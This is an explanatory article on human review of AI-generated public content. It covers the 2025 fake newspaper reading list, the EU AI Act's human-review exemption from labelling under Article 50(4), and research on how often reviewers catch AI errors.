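# Human oversight of AI in creative, educational and public-facing work

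## What human oversight means when AI output reaches the public

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people examine, correct, approve or stop what an AI system produces. It now matters in practice to publishers, government offices, schools and film studios because they use generative AI (software that produces new text, images or sound on request) for work that reaches the public or decides something about a person, such as news summaries, answers about tax forms, essay marks and book covers. Laws, contracts and professional codes increasingly require a human somewhere in the process. Under the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, whether a person has reviewed certain texts has legal consequences. Many of these requirements do not specify what the human has to do. A supplement that two large American newspapers printed in May 2025 is a well-documented example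 of what goes wrong when people assume that somebody else has checked the work.

### The reading list of May 2025

The supplement, "Heat Index: Your Guide to the Best of Summer", ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer on 15 May and in the Chicago Sun-Times on 18 May. It included a summer reading list of fifteen books. The authors were real, but most of the books did not exist. Isabel Allende never wrote *Tidewater Dreams*, and Percival Everett, who won the 2025 Pulitzer Prize for fiction, never wrote *The Rainmakers*. Only five of the fifteen entries were correct, according to *How an AI-generated summer reading list got published in major newspapers*, an NPR report carried by the Alabama station WBHM. An article in the Brazilian magazine Superinteressante, *Jornais americanos publicam falsa lista de livros inventada por IA*, divides the other ten into nine books that do not exist and one real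 novel credited to the wrong author.

Other pages had the same problem. Beres and Warzel (2025), in *At Least Two Newspapers Syndicated AI Garbage*, looked up two of the experts quoted in the supplement. "Dr. Catherine Furst", supposedly a food anthropologist at Cornell University, does not work there and does not seem to exist. Mark Ellison, whom the supplement presented as a coordinator for Great Smoky Mountains National Park, is real and works in that region, but he runs his own company and has never worked for the park service. He had once written about hammocks for North Carolina's tourism board, and he guessed that the chatbot had picked up his name there.

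The text came from Marco Buscaglia, a freelance writer, who told Beres and Warzel that he had used ChatGPT and, this time, had not checked its output. He sent his first draft to King Features, the Hearst subsidiary that sells comics, columns and inserts to newspapers. By his account, the syndicate accepted it without substantive changes. Bauder (2025), in *Newspaper fires writer who used AI to create a summer reading list*, reported for the Associated Press that King Features had a strict policy against AI-made content but Buscaglia had not disclosed his use of the tool, and that it was unclear who at the syndicate was supposed to edit him.

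In Chicago, the circulation department bought the section to save money and trusted King Features to edit it to newspaper standards. Nobody at Chicago Public Media, the nonprofit that owns the Sun-Times, read it before publication. A company vice-president admitted this in 404 Media's *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times* and said the company had not reviewed King Features inserts in the past either: "we falsely made the assumption there would be an editorial process for this". Ragan's *Chicago Sun-Times learns artificial intelligence the hard way* reports that Melissa Bell, the chief executive, later listed five human mistakes behind the affair, including her own quick approval of the deal. The Inquirer's newsroom also had no part in the section, although the paper's name was on the cover.

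Readers caught it. A book blogger posted the list on the evening of Monday 19 May, and by mid-morning on Tuesday the technology site 404 Media had published the story. King Features dropped the writer and told the Associated Press that only two papers had used the supplement, though The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A syndicated supplement published in The Inquirer had AI-generated content* (2025) quotes the syndicate as saying a "handful". Both papers pulled the section from their electronic editions. The Sun-Times did not charge subscribers for it and, in a statement reproduced in Miller's *Sun-Times in AI flap* (2025), called it unacceptable that readers had not learned that the section came from outside the newsroom. In a longer apology on 29 May, quoted in Belshaw's *It's so emblematic of the moment we're in*, Bell blamed people: "At every step in the process, people made choices to allow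 this to happen." She did not turn against the technology, and Roy (2026), in *Chicago Public Media on Building AI Tools That Serve the Audience*, describes Spanish translations that used to take the organisation days and now appear the same day.

Two months before the supplement appeared, a fifth of the Sun-Times staff had accepted buyouts, and Buscaglia said he had seen freelance rates as low as $15 for 500 words. A publisher that buys ready-made pages to save on labour has to give up some of that saving if it wants the pages checked.

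### Why the errors are hard to see

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program that has learned from an enormous amount of writing which pieces of text tend to follow which. When a user asks for a list of summer novels, the model writes it a word or fragment at a time, each time picking a likely continuation. A believable title is a likely continuation after "Isabel Allende", but nothing in that step checks whether the book exists. Many products can now search the web before they answer, which helps, but the model still generates the wording in the same way. A fluent, specific and false result is usually called a hallucination.

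Axios' *Chicago paper's "reading list" full of fake, likely AI-generated titles* (2025) reported in May 2025 that AI makers had not worked out how to detect or stop AI fabrications, and that users kept failing to check for them. Models have changed a great deal since, but these errors still reach print. Word&Way's *Summer Reads 2026* (2026) recounts how The New York Times found misattributed and made-up quotations created by AI in Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, a new book about AI's effect on truth.

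A careless human writer often leaves traces, such as a vague date or a misspelt name. A generated error is as polished as the true sentence next to it and often contains something true, as with Ellison, who really does know about hammocks. Experience is a weak defence against such errors. Peter Vandermeersch, a veteran journalist, worked from AI summaries of reports and trusted them. A reporter found fabricated quotations in fifteen of his newsletter's 53 posts, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. One of the people he had quoted wrote the Review's article and did not recognise the words.

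Reading such text is therefore a poor way to test it. An editor could have read the Allende entry three times for style and sense and found nothing wrong. The fault shows only when somebody checks the text against an outside source, such as a library catalogue, the original report or the person quoted. People also tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which psychologists call automation bias. So a rule that editors must "look over" AI text requires very little of them.

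### What the oversight is for

If somebody at King Features had looked up the fifteen titles, readers would have got fifteen real books. A check like this serves accuracy, the purpose of oversight that most people think of first. Oversight can also serve accountability, fairness to anyone assessed in the output, and human authorship, and a check that works well for accuracy may not help with any of these.

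Accountability means that an identifiable person or organisation answers for the output. The supplement failed here too. Buscaglia took the blame, King Features pointed at Buscaglia, and the newspapers pointed at King Features, though both had put their own logo on the front, as Beres and Warzel note. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) warns that merely inserting humans into a decision does not resolve accountability and may open new responsibility gaps. *Humanwashing* (2026), a critique of "human in the loop" as an assurance, quotes the charge that oversight policies let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and then shirk responsibility for the harm. This is a danger wherever a reviewer has the duty to approve output but lacks the time or power to refuse it, because the approval then protects only the organisation.

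Fairness concerns the person whom an AI-based decision is about. A student whose essay is marked wants a correct mark, but also wants a person to have considered the work and to be able to hear an objection. *Humanwashing* reports three problems that the scholar Eggert raises with meaningful human control (compliance, dignity and responsibility), and dignity comes close to this interest. Having a human in the procedure does not guarantee fair treatment. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which a machine's score did not make people's decisions more accurate and in some conditions widened the racial disparity in them, because the participants anchored on the score.

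Finally, human authorship is the interest in knowing that work published under a person's name is their own. This interest has little to do with accuracy, since a short story, for example, makes few factual claims.

The fields that use generative AI weight these purposes differently. In news, accuracy matters most, with accountability close behind, because a reader who spots an error needs a publisher who will correct it. Poynter's *Template for a public newsroom generative AI policy* (2025) covers both, stating that journalists remain responsible for whatever they publish and strive to verify what AI has generated. Accuracy also matters most in public information, such as a government's answers about benefits or voting, but accountability matters more there than in news. Someone who misses a deadline because a government chatbot gave a wrong answer cannot turn to a competing government,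 and will want to know whether the office stands behind that answer.

When AI helps with marking, the main concern is fairness to the student. *AI and Human Oversight* argues that AI should support professional judgment, not replace it, in fields such as criminal justice, on grounds of accountability and human dignity. The same reasoning applies to exam marks, which matter less than criminal sentences but can still close off a course or a career.

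In creative work, oversight is meant to protect authorship, and people dispute whether that purpose is worth enforcing. In May 2026 critics alleged that a story that had won a prize from the literary magazine Granta was AI-generated. In *A literary A.I. scandal arrives (This week in books)*, Bransford (2026) saw all the hallmarks of AI writing in the story but noted that there was no proof and no reliable detection tool. He fears false accusations more than he fears writers using AI, and he expects those accusations to fall hardest on idiosyncratic and marginalised writers. He also suspects that readers will come to care about AI use no more than they care about typewriters. He may be right about readers, but a prize jury honours a person for having written something, so it has to care who wrote it.

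### When the human steps in

Human review, in the strict sense, means that a person with relevant knowledge examines the substance of an AI output before anyone uses or publishes it. It is part of a human-in-the-loop arrangement, in which no output takes effect until a person approves it. In a human-on-the-loop arrangement, outputs take effect immediately while a person monitors them and can intervene. Review after publication is looser still. Nobody monitors the outputs as they go out, but someone later examines a sample, or those that draw complaints, and corrects or withdraws the bad ones.

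Sources define the terms for human oversight differently, which matters when a contract or policy uses them without a definition. The *Catalog of General Ethical Requirements for AI Certification* (2024), which draws on the work of a European Union expert group, defines "in the loop" as human intervention at every stage of a system's life. No newspaper could do that with a chatbot it rents. The catalog also defines "human in command" as the ability to oversee the system's activity as a whole. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* uses "over the loop" to mean that people set objectives and review aggregate performance.

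That work also identifies a weakness in each mode. Approving every output gives the strongest control, but it is slow, and reviewers facing high volume start to rubber-stamp. Monitoring preserves speed but depends on vigilance, which fades. Aggregate review can handle any volume but detects harm to individuals late. The work proposes layering the modes according to the stakes. A newsroom might require an editor's approval for every AI-drafted obituary, monitor weather summaries as they run, and review a month's corrections to decide whether to keep the tool. The Poynter template already mixes modes. It has journalists verify what they publish but allows chatbot answers to go out without prior review so long as the tool has safeguards and the editorial team monitors it regularly.

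How much harm a late check can undo depends on the medium. The Sun-Times, which has a paid Sunday circulation of 51,000, could replace the supplement in its electronic edition with a note, but the printed copies were already in people's homes. A web page is easy to correct, but the correction doesn't reach people who have read it and left. When an AI agent plans and carries out a long task, people cannot approve each action, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. If the task produces an article or a picture, an editor can still hold back the finished piece.

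### The six parts of a requirement

To apply the rule "An editor must approve AI summaries", or to tell whether someone has broken it, people need to know which outputs it covers, who reviews them, what the reviewer does, who answers for the result, what record remains and what happens after a breach. The table specifies all six for a news publisher, though another publisher could reasonably choose differently.

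| Part | What it settles | "An editor must approve AI summaries" |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs covered | Which AI outputs need review | Every article summary that an AI tool drafts for the website, app or newsletter, including summaries of agency copy and later updates |
| Reviewer | Who may review, and with what knowledge | A desk editor who knows the subject and has training in the tool's typical errors |
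| Act of review | What the reviewer must do | Read the summary against the full article, check each name, figure and quotation, then approve, rewrite or reject |
| Responsible person | Who answers for the result | The head of the desk inside the company; the publisher in law |
| Record | What evidence remains | The AI draft, the published version, the editor's name, the time and the decision |
| Sanction | What follows a breach | The summary comes down, with a correction if it was wrong; a desk that repeats the breach loses the tool |

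The one-line version specifies only which outputs are reviewed and who reviews them, and only roughly. It requires the editor to "approve" an article but not to read it, so an editor can comply by clicking a button without opening the article. The table's third column fixes this by giving the editor editorial control, which is the power, exercised in practice, to approve, alter or reject the substance of a text before publication. The recorded decision is the sign-off. The publisher, in the fourth row, has editorial responsibility, which means it is legally responsible for publishing the text, whoever approved it.

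Research on oversight supports several of these parts. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which grew out of a seminar of computer scientists, lawyers, psychologists and philosophers, counts oversight as deliberate only where an organisation has designated people for it, trained them and given them a place in its structure. It also says oversight should be effective, meaning that it reduces the frequency and severity of harm. A publisher can complete all six rows and still fail that test if its editors compare summaries with articles but miss the errors.

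King Features' ban on AI content had a clear scope and a real sanction, since Buscaglia lost his work there for breaking it. But it had no visible reviewer or act of review, so it depended on a freelancer admitting a breach. The Sun-Times' new rule, as a spokesman stated it to Ragan, has a better scope. It covers all licensed content, whether or not anyone admits to using AI, and requires that the content identify its source and not be presented as the newsroom's own. It also assigns review to a new Standards team with editors from the company's newsrooms. The spokesman's wording includes no record or sanction, doesn't say who is responsible for a missed error, and describes the review only as "reviewed", which could mean calling Cornell about Dr. Furst or glancing at the layout.

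## What the EU AI Act counts as human review

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act has required organisations that use AI professionally to label AI-generated text about matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Publishers who want to leave the label off therefore need to know what kind of reading the law accepts as review.

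The duty to label falls on the deployer, meaning whoever uses an AI system under its own authority, such as a newspaper or a ministry. Article 50(2) separately requires the provider, the company that develops the system and supplies it under its own name, to mark the output with a signal that machines can detect. Human review exempts the deployer from labelling but doesn't change the provider's duty. A reviewed article can therefore run without a notice to readers and still contain a watermark.

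Two documents explain how to apply Article 50(4). The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the EU's executive body reads each term and give examples. Companies can sign the second document, Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (June 2026), to show how they comply. The Commission judged the Code adequate on 8 July but added, according to Mondaq's *Commission Assesses Code Of Practice On Transparency Of AI-generated Content*, that signing it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

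The guidelines are now final. On 20 July the Commission approved a draft, in the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026). The download page, the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), now describes them as adopted and offers them in 23 languages. The Commission published them in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, on 12 November, according to InfoEUROPA's *Transparencia sistemas de IA en Europa* (2026), a notice from the University of Valencia, and Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026), an American law firm's commentary. The phrases about human review that Jones Walker quotes match the July text. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission wrote them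 partly for the national authorities that enforce Article 50, so a publisher would be unwise to ignore them.

### Which texts the rule covers

Article 50(4) applies to text that AI has written or altered and that a deployer publishes to inform people about matters of public interest. Under the European Commission's reading, a text is published when a fairly large and indeterminate number of unrelated people could read it, at once or one after another, even if they must pay. This includes text on a subscriber-only news site, but not a professional letter, a message to a small closed chat group or a notice on a company's internal network.

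A text informs the public if it is intended to communicate knowledge, opinions or facts. The rule therefore covers an AI-written opinion column as well as a news report, but not a very short text that conveys none of these. Matters of public interest are those that are relevant to society at large, locally or internationally, and merit debate or scrutiny. The Commission lists politics, public administration, justice, fundamental rights, public security, health, the environment and consumer safety, along with any economic, financial, political, scientific or cultural development that may be a subject of public debate. This last category could cover most of what a newspaper publishes.

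| Text | Covered? | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| An AI summary, on a newspaper's website, of a reporter's article about a town council decision | Yes | Public administration |
| AI-altered parts of a lifestyle-site article on how diets affect a disease in middle-aged women | Yes | Public health |
| An AI-altered report for investors on a listed company's website | Yes | Financial information, open to everyone |
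| A weather institute's AI-generated storm warning on social media | Yes | Public safety |
| An AI-generated fantasy novel | No | It does not set out to inform |
| AI-altered advertising copy or product descriptions | No, unless they make claims about matters such as health, consumer safety or sustainability | Ordinary selling is not a matter of public interest |
| A news summary that a chatbot writes for the user who asked | No | Only that user can read it |
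| A consultant's AI-altered advice to a client on complying with a law | No | It is not published |

A newspaper that posts one AI summary of the council decision must label the summary or have someone review it. Oddly, Article 50(4) does not apply if thousands of residents each ask a chatbot about the same decision, because each answer is private. The chatbot's provider must still make clear that people are dealing with an AI system.

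The "Heat Index" reading list would have been a borderline case if a European newspaper had printed it. A list of novels communicates opinions, but it is doubtful that beach reading merits public scrutiny. The newspaper also might not have been a deployer. The Commission treats a company as a deployer when it decides for what purposes and how to use the AI system, even when freelancers operate the system on its behalf and under its control. A company is not a deployer if it merely commissions an advertisement without deciding whether or how the agency uses AI, or if it only passes on what others have generated. Buscaglia, the freelancer, used ChatGPT without telling King Features, and the newspapers bought a finished section. The most likely deployer is therefore Buscaglia, and the companies that printed and sold his work might have had no duty to label it.

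A text published before 2 August 2026 needs no label, but one generated before that date and published later needs one unless it qualifies for the exemption.

### Images, sound and video

Human review removes the labelling requirement only for text. A newspaper must still label an AI-generated photograph that is a deep fake, even if a picture editor has checked it thoroughly.

The Act defines a deep fake as AI-generated or manipulated image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The European Commission counts a subject as "existing" if it could plausibly exist. Mondaq describes the rule more narrowly, as covering only content that resembles a real, identifiable subject, and a publisher who followed that description might leave out labels that the Commission expects. Content can be a deep fake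 even if the deployer doesn't intend to deceive anyone. A sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower and mice arguing in human language about cheese are not deep fakes. Minor changes such as colour correction or noise reduction don't usually make content a deep fake, but substantial AI editing of the background in a news photograph may.

Mondaq also says that the obligation applies however small or private the audience is. That is roughly right for deep fakes, since one of the Commission's examples is an AI avatar of a chief executive congratulating employees, but it is wrong for text, which the rule covers only once it is published.

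The disclosure rule is lighter for deep fakes in evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional works. The deployer must still disclose them, but in a way that does not hamper the display or enjoyment of the work. The Commission justifies this by the freedom of expression and of the arts. It reads "evidently" strictly because the risk of deception remains. The audience must be able to recognise the kind of work from its style, from where it appears or from what people expect there. A film with a digital replica of a dead actor qualifies, as does a manipulated picture that clearly mocks a politician's decisions. A realistic synthetic influencer demonstrating a sponsored product does not qualify, nor do realistic AI-generated Holocaust scenes on social media. Works that are both creative and informative need the ordinary label, which matters for documentaries.

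In Commitment 3 of the Code, Bontcheva and colleagues set out practical steps for disclosing deep fakes. Signatories use an icon or equivalent label whose main element is the letters "AI", place it to suit the work and keep it perceptible long enough for people to notice. On a website, the label may sit next to the video frame instead of inside it. A gallery can put it in the exhibition leaflet, a cinema on the ticket, and a seller of discs on the packaging. The Code requires disclosure no later than the first exposure to the deep fake, yet it also lists end credits as a possible place, even though the audience has watched the whole film by then. A careful distributor would put the notice at the start or in the accompanying description.

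The lighter regime does not override other people's rights. A film company that properly discloses its replica of an actor must still comply with data protection and intellectual property law.

### When a text needs no label

A deployer may leave the label off a text on a matter of public interest if a human has reviewed the text or an editorial body has exercised editorial control over it, and if a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The European Commission calls these conditions cumulative, so a text still needs a label if an expert has checked it but nobody holds editorial responsibility, or if a company holds that responsibility but nobody has checked the text.

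In the Code, Bontcheva and colleagues require signatories to label "published text", which they define as text without human review or editorial control "and" for which nobody holds editorial responsibility. Taken literally, this requires a label only when both review and responsibility are missing, so a company could post unchecked AI articles without a label if it took editorial responsibility for them. Article 50(4), which the Code reproduces on the next page, does not allow this, and the Code's Commitment 4 requires review as well as responsibility. The definition looks like a drafting error, and a signatory who relied on it would be taking a risk, since the Commission says that the Code does not replace the Act.

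The Commission interprets human review strictly, as a deliberate examination of a text's substance by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement about the subject. Its examples are academic peer review and professional validation chains, in which specialists approve a document in turn. The review must at least include fact-checking, so an editor who reads a text only for style and sense does not meet this standard.

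Editorial control is the power of a responsible editorial entity, such as an editor-in-chief, to approve, alter or reject the substance of a text. The entity must use that power on substantive grounds, which the Commission says include fact-checking and the trustworthiness of sources. Human review, by contrast, is something a person does to the text. No editor-in-chief can check every summary personally. In its example of a newspaper summary that qualifies, the Commission says only that the summary was under the editor-in-chief's control, so the newspaper is free to decide who reads it. Editorial control is therefore easier than human review for a large newsroom to meet, but approval without substantive engagement fails under either term.

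Editorial responsibility covers the review as well as the publication, and an individual, an editorial board or a publishing company can hold it. The Commission wants the term interpreted in line with the European Media Freedom Act, the EU's law on media services, but the two definitions do not quite match. Under the media law, editorial responsibility means effective control over the selection and organisation of content, whether or not national law makes anyone liable for it. At a newspaper, the same company usually has both control and liability. If a research institute lets its members post freely on its blog, it may be liable for posts it does not control, and it is less clear who holds editorial responsibility.

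Under the guidelines, the identity and contact details of the responsible person, company or function should be public and easy to find, for instance in a website's terms and conditions or in the colophon of a printed work (the note naming its publisher). The Commission is stricter about AI labels, which do not count if they appear only in terms of use that people rarely read. The reader of an exempt article may therefore see nothing on the page about AI and have to search the terms and conditions to find out where to send a complaint.

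### Checks that do not count

According to the European Commission, human review does not include correcting spelling and grammar, automated checking, or quick approval by someone who has not engaged with the substance. Having an editorial policy is not enough on its own, so King Features' ban on AI content would not have helped it here.

The guidelines give examples of AI-generated or AI-altered text that needs a label and text that is exempt. Articles need a label if one AI system writes them, another reviews them and a human editor then corrects the grammar. A self-published, AI-generated book on climate change also needs one if nobody competent has reviewed it. A research centre's AI-altered blog is exempt when colleagues have peer-reviewed it and the centre takes responsibility for it. A listed company's sustainability reports are exempt once professionals in relevant functions, such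 as compliance, have reviewed them. The Commission also accepts AI-generated public safety warnings that an official approves before they go out, though it describes no check beyond the approval. Presumably the official must examine the warning before approving it, because the rules exclude cursory approval.

Review also counts only for the version the reviewer saw. If somebody uses AI to modify, supplement or reformulate the text after sign-off, it counts as AI-generated or manipulated again, and any substantive AI change voids the exemption. This is easy to do by accident in publishing software that offers to shorten, retitle or summarise a finished article.

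### From a council vote to the website

Suppose a regional newspaper in Belgium uses an AI system to draft short reports in Dutch on council meetings. The system receives the minutes of a meeting at which councillors voted to close a swimming pool, and writes a 300-word draft. The draft gives the vote as 19 to 12, but the minutes record it as 17 to 14. It also states that the pool will close in 2028, although the council made the closure conditional on finding money for a new pool.

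The newspaper does not have to label the draft while it is unpublished. If the software posted it straight to the website, the newspaper would have to disclose that AI wrote it. The Code of Practice suggests placing the label above the text, near the headline or in a colophon at the beginning.

A sub-editor corrects the punctuation and trims a sentence. The report would still need a label, since she has not examined the substance. Then the reporter who covers the council compares the draft with the minutes, corrects the vote, restores the condition and rings a councillor to confirm it. He signs off the report. The publishing company holds editorial responsibility and gives its contact details on the website. The newspaper can now publish without a label, although AI wrote most of the sentences. The exemption would also have applied if the reporter had checked every fact and found nothing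 to change, because it does not depend on how much he rewrote.

The newspaper also has a French edition, so the system translates the approved report. The reporter has not seen the French text, so his approval does not cover it. The European Commission lists an AI-supported translation of a human-written article as exempt if a human has reviewed the translation. The same should hold for an AI-drafted article that has passed review in its original language. Someone who reads both languages therefore has to compare the two versions, or the French report needs a label even though the Dutch one does not.

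The next morning the web desk asks the system to shorten the third Dutch paragraph for people reading on phones. The new paragraph says that the pool "will close in 2028", a mistake the reporter had removed the day before. Because the change is substantive, the Dutch edition loses the exemption. It would have kept the exemption if the software had only moved a comma. The French edition still follows the approved version, so it remains exempt.

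The newspaper can now add a label, or the reporter can spend a few minutes checking the new paragraph and sign off again. The Commission does not discuss repeat reviews, but Article 50(4) requires only that the text has undergone review, so a second review should restore the exception. The Code lets signatories label only the AI-generated or manipulated part of a text where appropriate. But the rest of the report also began as an AI draft, and the Commission writes that the exception becomes void, without limiting this to the altered passage. If the newspaper chooses a label, labelling the whole report would be safer.

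If the newspaper also generates a realistic image of the empty pool, it must label that image as a deep fake, even if the reporter has thoroughly checked the article's text.

### A label or a review

Article 50(4) did not oblige the newspaper to check its report. The rule requires disclosure unless the publisher reviews the text. The newspaper could have published the first draft, with the wrong vote and the unconditional closing date, and met its duty by putting a label near the headline. Bontcheva and colleagues state that the label is meant to inform people about the artificial origin of content, not its trustworthiness.

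Jones Walker describes the exemption as a way to avoid labelling in exchange for "real human responsibility for accuracy". This is a fair description, but only publishers who want to avoid the label have to take on that responsibility. A site that produces hundreds of cheap articles a day, for readers who do not mind a small "AI" label at the top, has no reason under Article 50(4) to employ a fact-checker, though defamation law, professional codes or the fear of losing readers may give it one.

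Whether publishers choose review depends partly on how labels affect their readers. Jones Walker mentions industry research that reportedly found disclosing generative AI substantially reduced clicks on advertisements, though the firm does not vouch for the finding, and news readers may behave differently. If labels do put readers off, publishers have a reason to review their AI text properly, but also a reason to risk a fine by claiming a review that barely happened.

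Jones Walker also points to research on misinformation warnings, which found that when some false content has a warning, people may find the rest more credible (an "implied truth effect"). The firm tentatively suggests that AI labels could work in the same way. An unlabelled article may have been written by a person, written by AI and checked by a person, or published in breach of the rule, and a reader cannot tell which. If readers do trust unlabelled text more, how far that trust is justified depends heavily on how strictly authorities interpret "review".

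### What the definition leaves open

The reviewer must have knowledge of the text's subject, but the European Commission does not say how much. A council reporter plainly knows enough to check a report on a council vote. The lifestyle article about diets and disease is a harder case, because an experienced health editor without medical training could compare its claims with published studies but might not notice that a study was too small to support them. The Commission's mention of peer review suggests that the reviewer should be an expert in the field. Its example of compliance staff checking a sustainability report suggests a looser standard, since a compliance officer may know the reporting rules well but know little about measuring emissions. The definition also does not require any knowledge of the errors that AI systems tend to make.

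Human review under the Act does not require a second person. A blogger who knows climate science could prompt an AI system for an article, check the facts, publish it and hold editorial responsibility alone. The climate book in the guidelines does not qualify because nobody competent reviewed it, which implies that a competent author's own review might have been enough. This helps small publishers, who could have to label everything if a second reader were compulsory. Self-review is also a weaker safeguard than the separate editor many readers will imagine when they hear that a text was reviewed.

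"Substantive" is even harder to interpret. The Commission requires fact-checking but does not say whether the reviewer has to check each claim or may concentrate on names, figures and quotations. It also does not say what the reviewer should check them against. For the swimming pool, the minutes are the obvious source. Someone who compared the report with another website that had copied the same mistake would have done a kind of fact-check but missed the mistake. Automated review does not meet the test, yet a human reviewer may well use an AI search tool to find sources. On a sensible reading, the reviewer can use the tool but has to look at the sources it finds.

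The exemption depends on how carefully a text is reviewed, so a publisher keeps it if a diligent reviewer misses an error but does not earn it if a careless reviewer approves an accurate text. This is fairer to publishers than a rule that punished every mistake. But a newsroom can satisfy Article 50(4) without showing that its reviews find errors, which *Keeping an Eye on AI* would require for effective oversight.

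Whether an AI change after sign-off voids the exemption depends on the same word. Article 50(2) offers a possible test, since providers need not mark output where the system only assists with standard editing or does not substantially alter the input or its meaning. That exception covers the provider's marking and not the deployer's label, so it does not settle the question, but a test based on meaning makes sense here too. Deleting the six words "if the council finds the money" changes the news, while replacing every semicolon in the report changes nothing that a reader would act on. A new headline will often fail this test, because it has to compress the story into a few words and is the part most people read.

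Publishers will have to make these judgements before any court has given guidance. The Commission calls its guidelines a first interpretation and says it will revisit them in light of experience, including decisions by market surveillance authorities and the Court of Justice.

### Why media firms may keep their own procedures

Under Commitment 4, Bontcheva and colleagues let media service providers, such as newspapers and broadcasters, rely on the exemption by applying their existing review procedures, provided they already follow editorial standards and are subject to regulation or self-regulation. Every other signatory must establish or maintain a policy for review or editorial control before publication. The policy must identify who holds editorial responsibility, with their name, role and contact details, and outline the measures and staff devoted to review. It may be proportionate to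 the organisation's size and need not document each review.

The European Commission takes the same approach, partly because editorial responsibility already has a meaning in EU media law. A separate system for AI text would make newsrooms apply two sets of rules to the same decision. Another reason is press freedom, since under the Code, Commitment 4 must not affect media freedom, editorial independence or the protection of journalists' sources. If an authority could demand to see how an editor checked a sensitive story, it might learn who the source was.

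The better reading of the rules is that a media firm may choose how it reviews a text, but someone with the relevant knowledge must have checked that text before it appeared. The Code's commitment on internal processes lets media firms use their established procedures only to the extent that these comply with the Act. Commitment 4 has no such proviso, so a publisher could argue that following a bad procedure is enough. Before May 2025, for example, the Sun-Times' established procedure for King Features inserts was not to read them. That argument should fail, because Article 50(4) still requires that the text itself has undergone review or editorial control, and the Commission does not accept the mere existence of a policy.

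## How well people catch AI errors

Article 50(4) does not require a review to find every mistake. Researchers have tried to measure how many mistakes careful people find, usually by putting errors into AI output and counting how many the reviewers remove. Across these studies, reviewers found from about a third to more than four-fifths of the errors, depending largely on the kind of error and on what they could compare the output with.

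### Doctors, online workers and peer reviewers

The experiment closest to an editor's job involved doctors. In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, summarised in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians received 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained errors. The physicians could edit every draft before sending it, but on average they failed to fix two-thirds of the faulty ones, and only one physician fixed all four. epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts were sent without any edits. Yet 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy. They were reading texts in their own field, so they had the relevant knowledge that the European Commission wants in a reviewer. These figures are only rough estimates, though, because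 the study included just 20 doctors from one hospital system.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, gave a simpler task to 2,784 people recruited online in the United States. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and had to accept the figure or mark it as wrong. The researchers wrote the figures themselves to control the errors. Participants caught 82% of misspelt figures, such as those with two confused digits, and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for a valid figure, although the rules appeared at the bottom of every screen. The wrong vote count in the swimming pool report is like the confused digits, because anyone can check it against the minutes. A sentence that misstated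 the legal effect of the vote would be much harder to catch.

The Commission gives academic peer review as an example of human review, but peer reviewers have missed references to works that do not exist. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports that at least 53 of the 5,290 papers accepted for NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, contained fabricated citations. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) found nearly 300 papers with invented references across six language technology conferences, and the numbers had risen steeply from two papers at one conference in 2024. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) counted 3 invented references in the 2025 proceedings of a computing education conference and 17 in the 2026 proceedings. These counts do not give a catch rate, because conferences seldom publish the papers they reject. Reviewers who focus on a paper's argument may not look up any of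 its references.

Human review can also work well. *For the record*, a survey of research on software that writes up medical consultations, reports that it cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. One likely reason is that the clinician was present at the conversation and knows roughly what the note should contain. However, clinicians in simulations spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft note.

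Reviewers who miss errors tend not to realize it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised AI agents whose work sometimes contained a fault with no visible sign. Participants who missed the fault often said they were highly confident, and learning the outcome did not make them less confident in the next round. This is a reason for caution about surveys such as *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026). Many of its 1,503 American respondents reported checking AI output, but people can check and still miss the error.

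### Why the errors get through

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people accept something false that a machine has produced, from errors of omission, in which they overlook something the machine has missed. Omissions are especially hard to spot because the reviewer has to notice that something is absent. For example, an AI draft about a new pool may leave out the condition that the council must first find the money, and the reviewer would see nothing wrong on the page.

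*Augmentation or erosion?* identifies an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate of automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong, compared with 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced radiologists. Expertise gave substantial protection, but the very experienced radiologists still gave a wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Few organisations would keep a product that was wrong in 30% of cases, so the experiment is better evidence of how people respond to bad advice than of how often they will receive it.

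Confidence in AI also affects how well people catch its errors. About 1,200 of Beck and colleagues' participants had answered questions about their attitudes to AI roughly a week earlier. Those who viewed AI favourably missed more errors. Sceptics were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct figures. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes a similar effect among teachers, who were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh mark if they thought an AI had given it.

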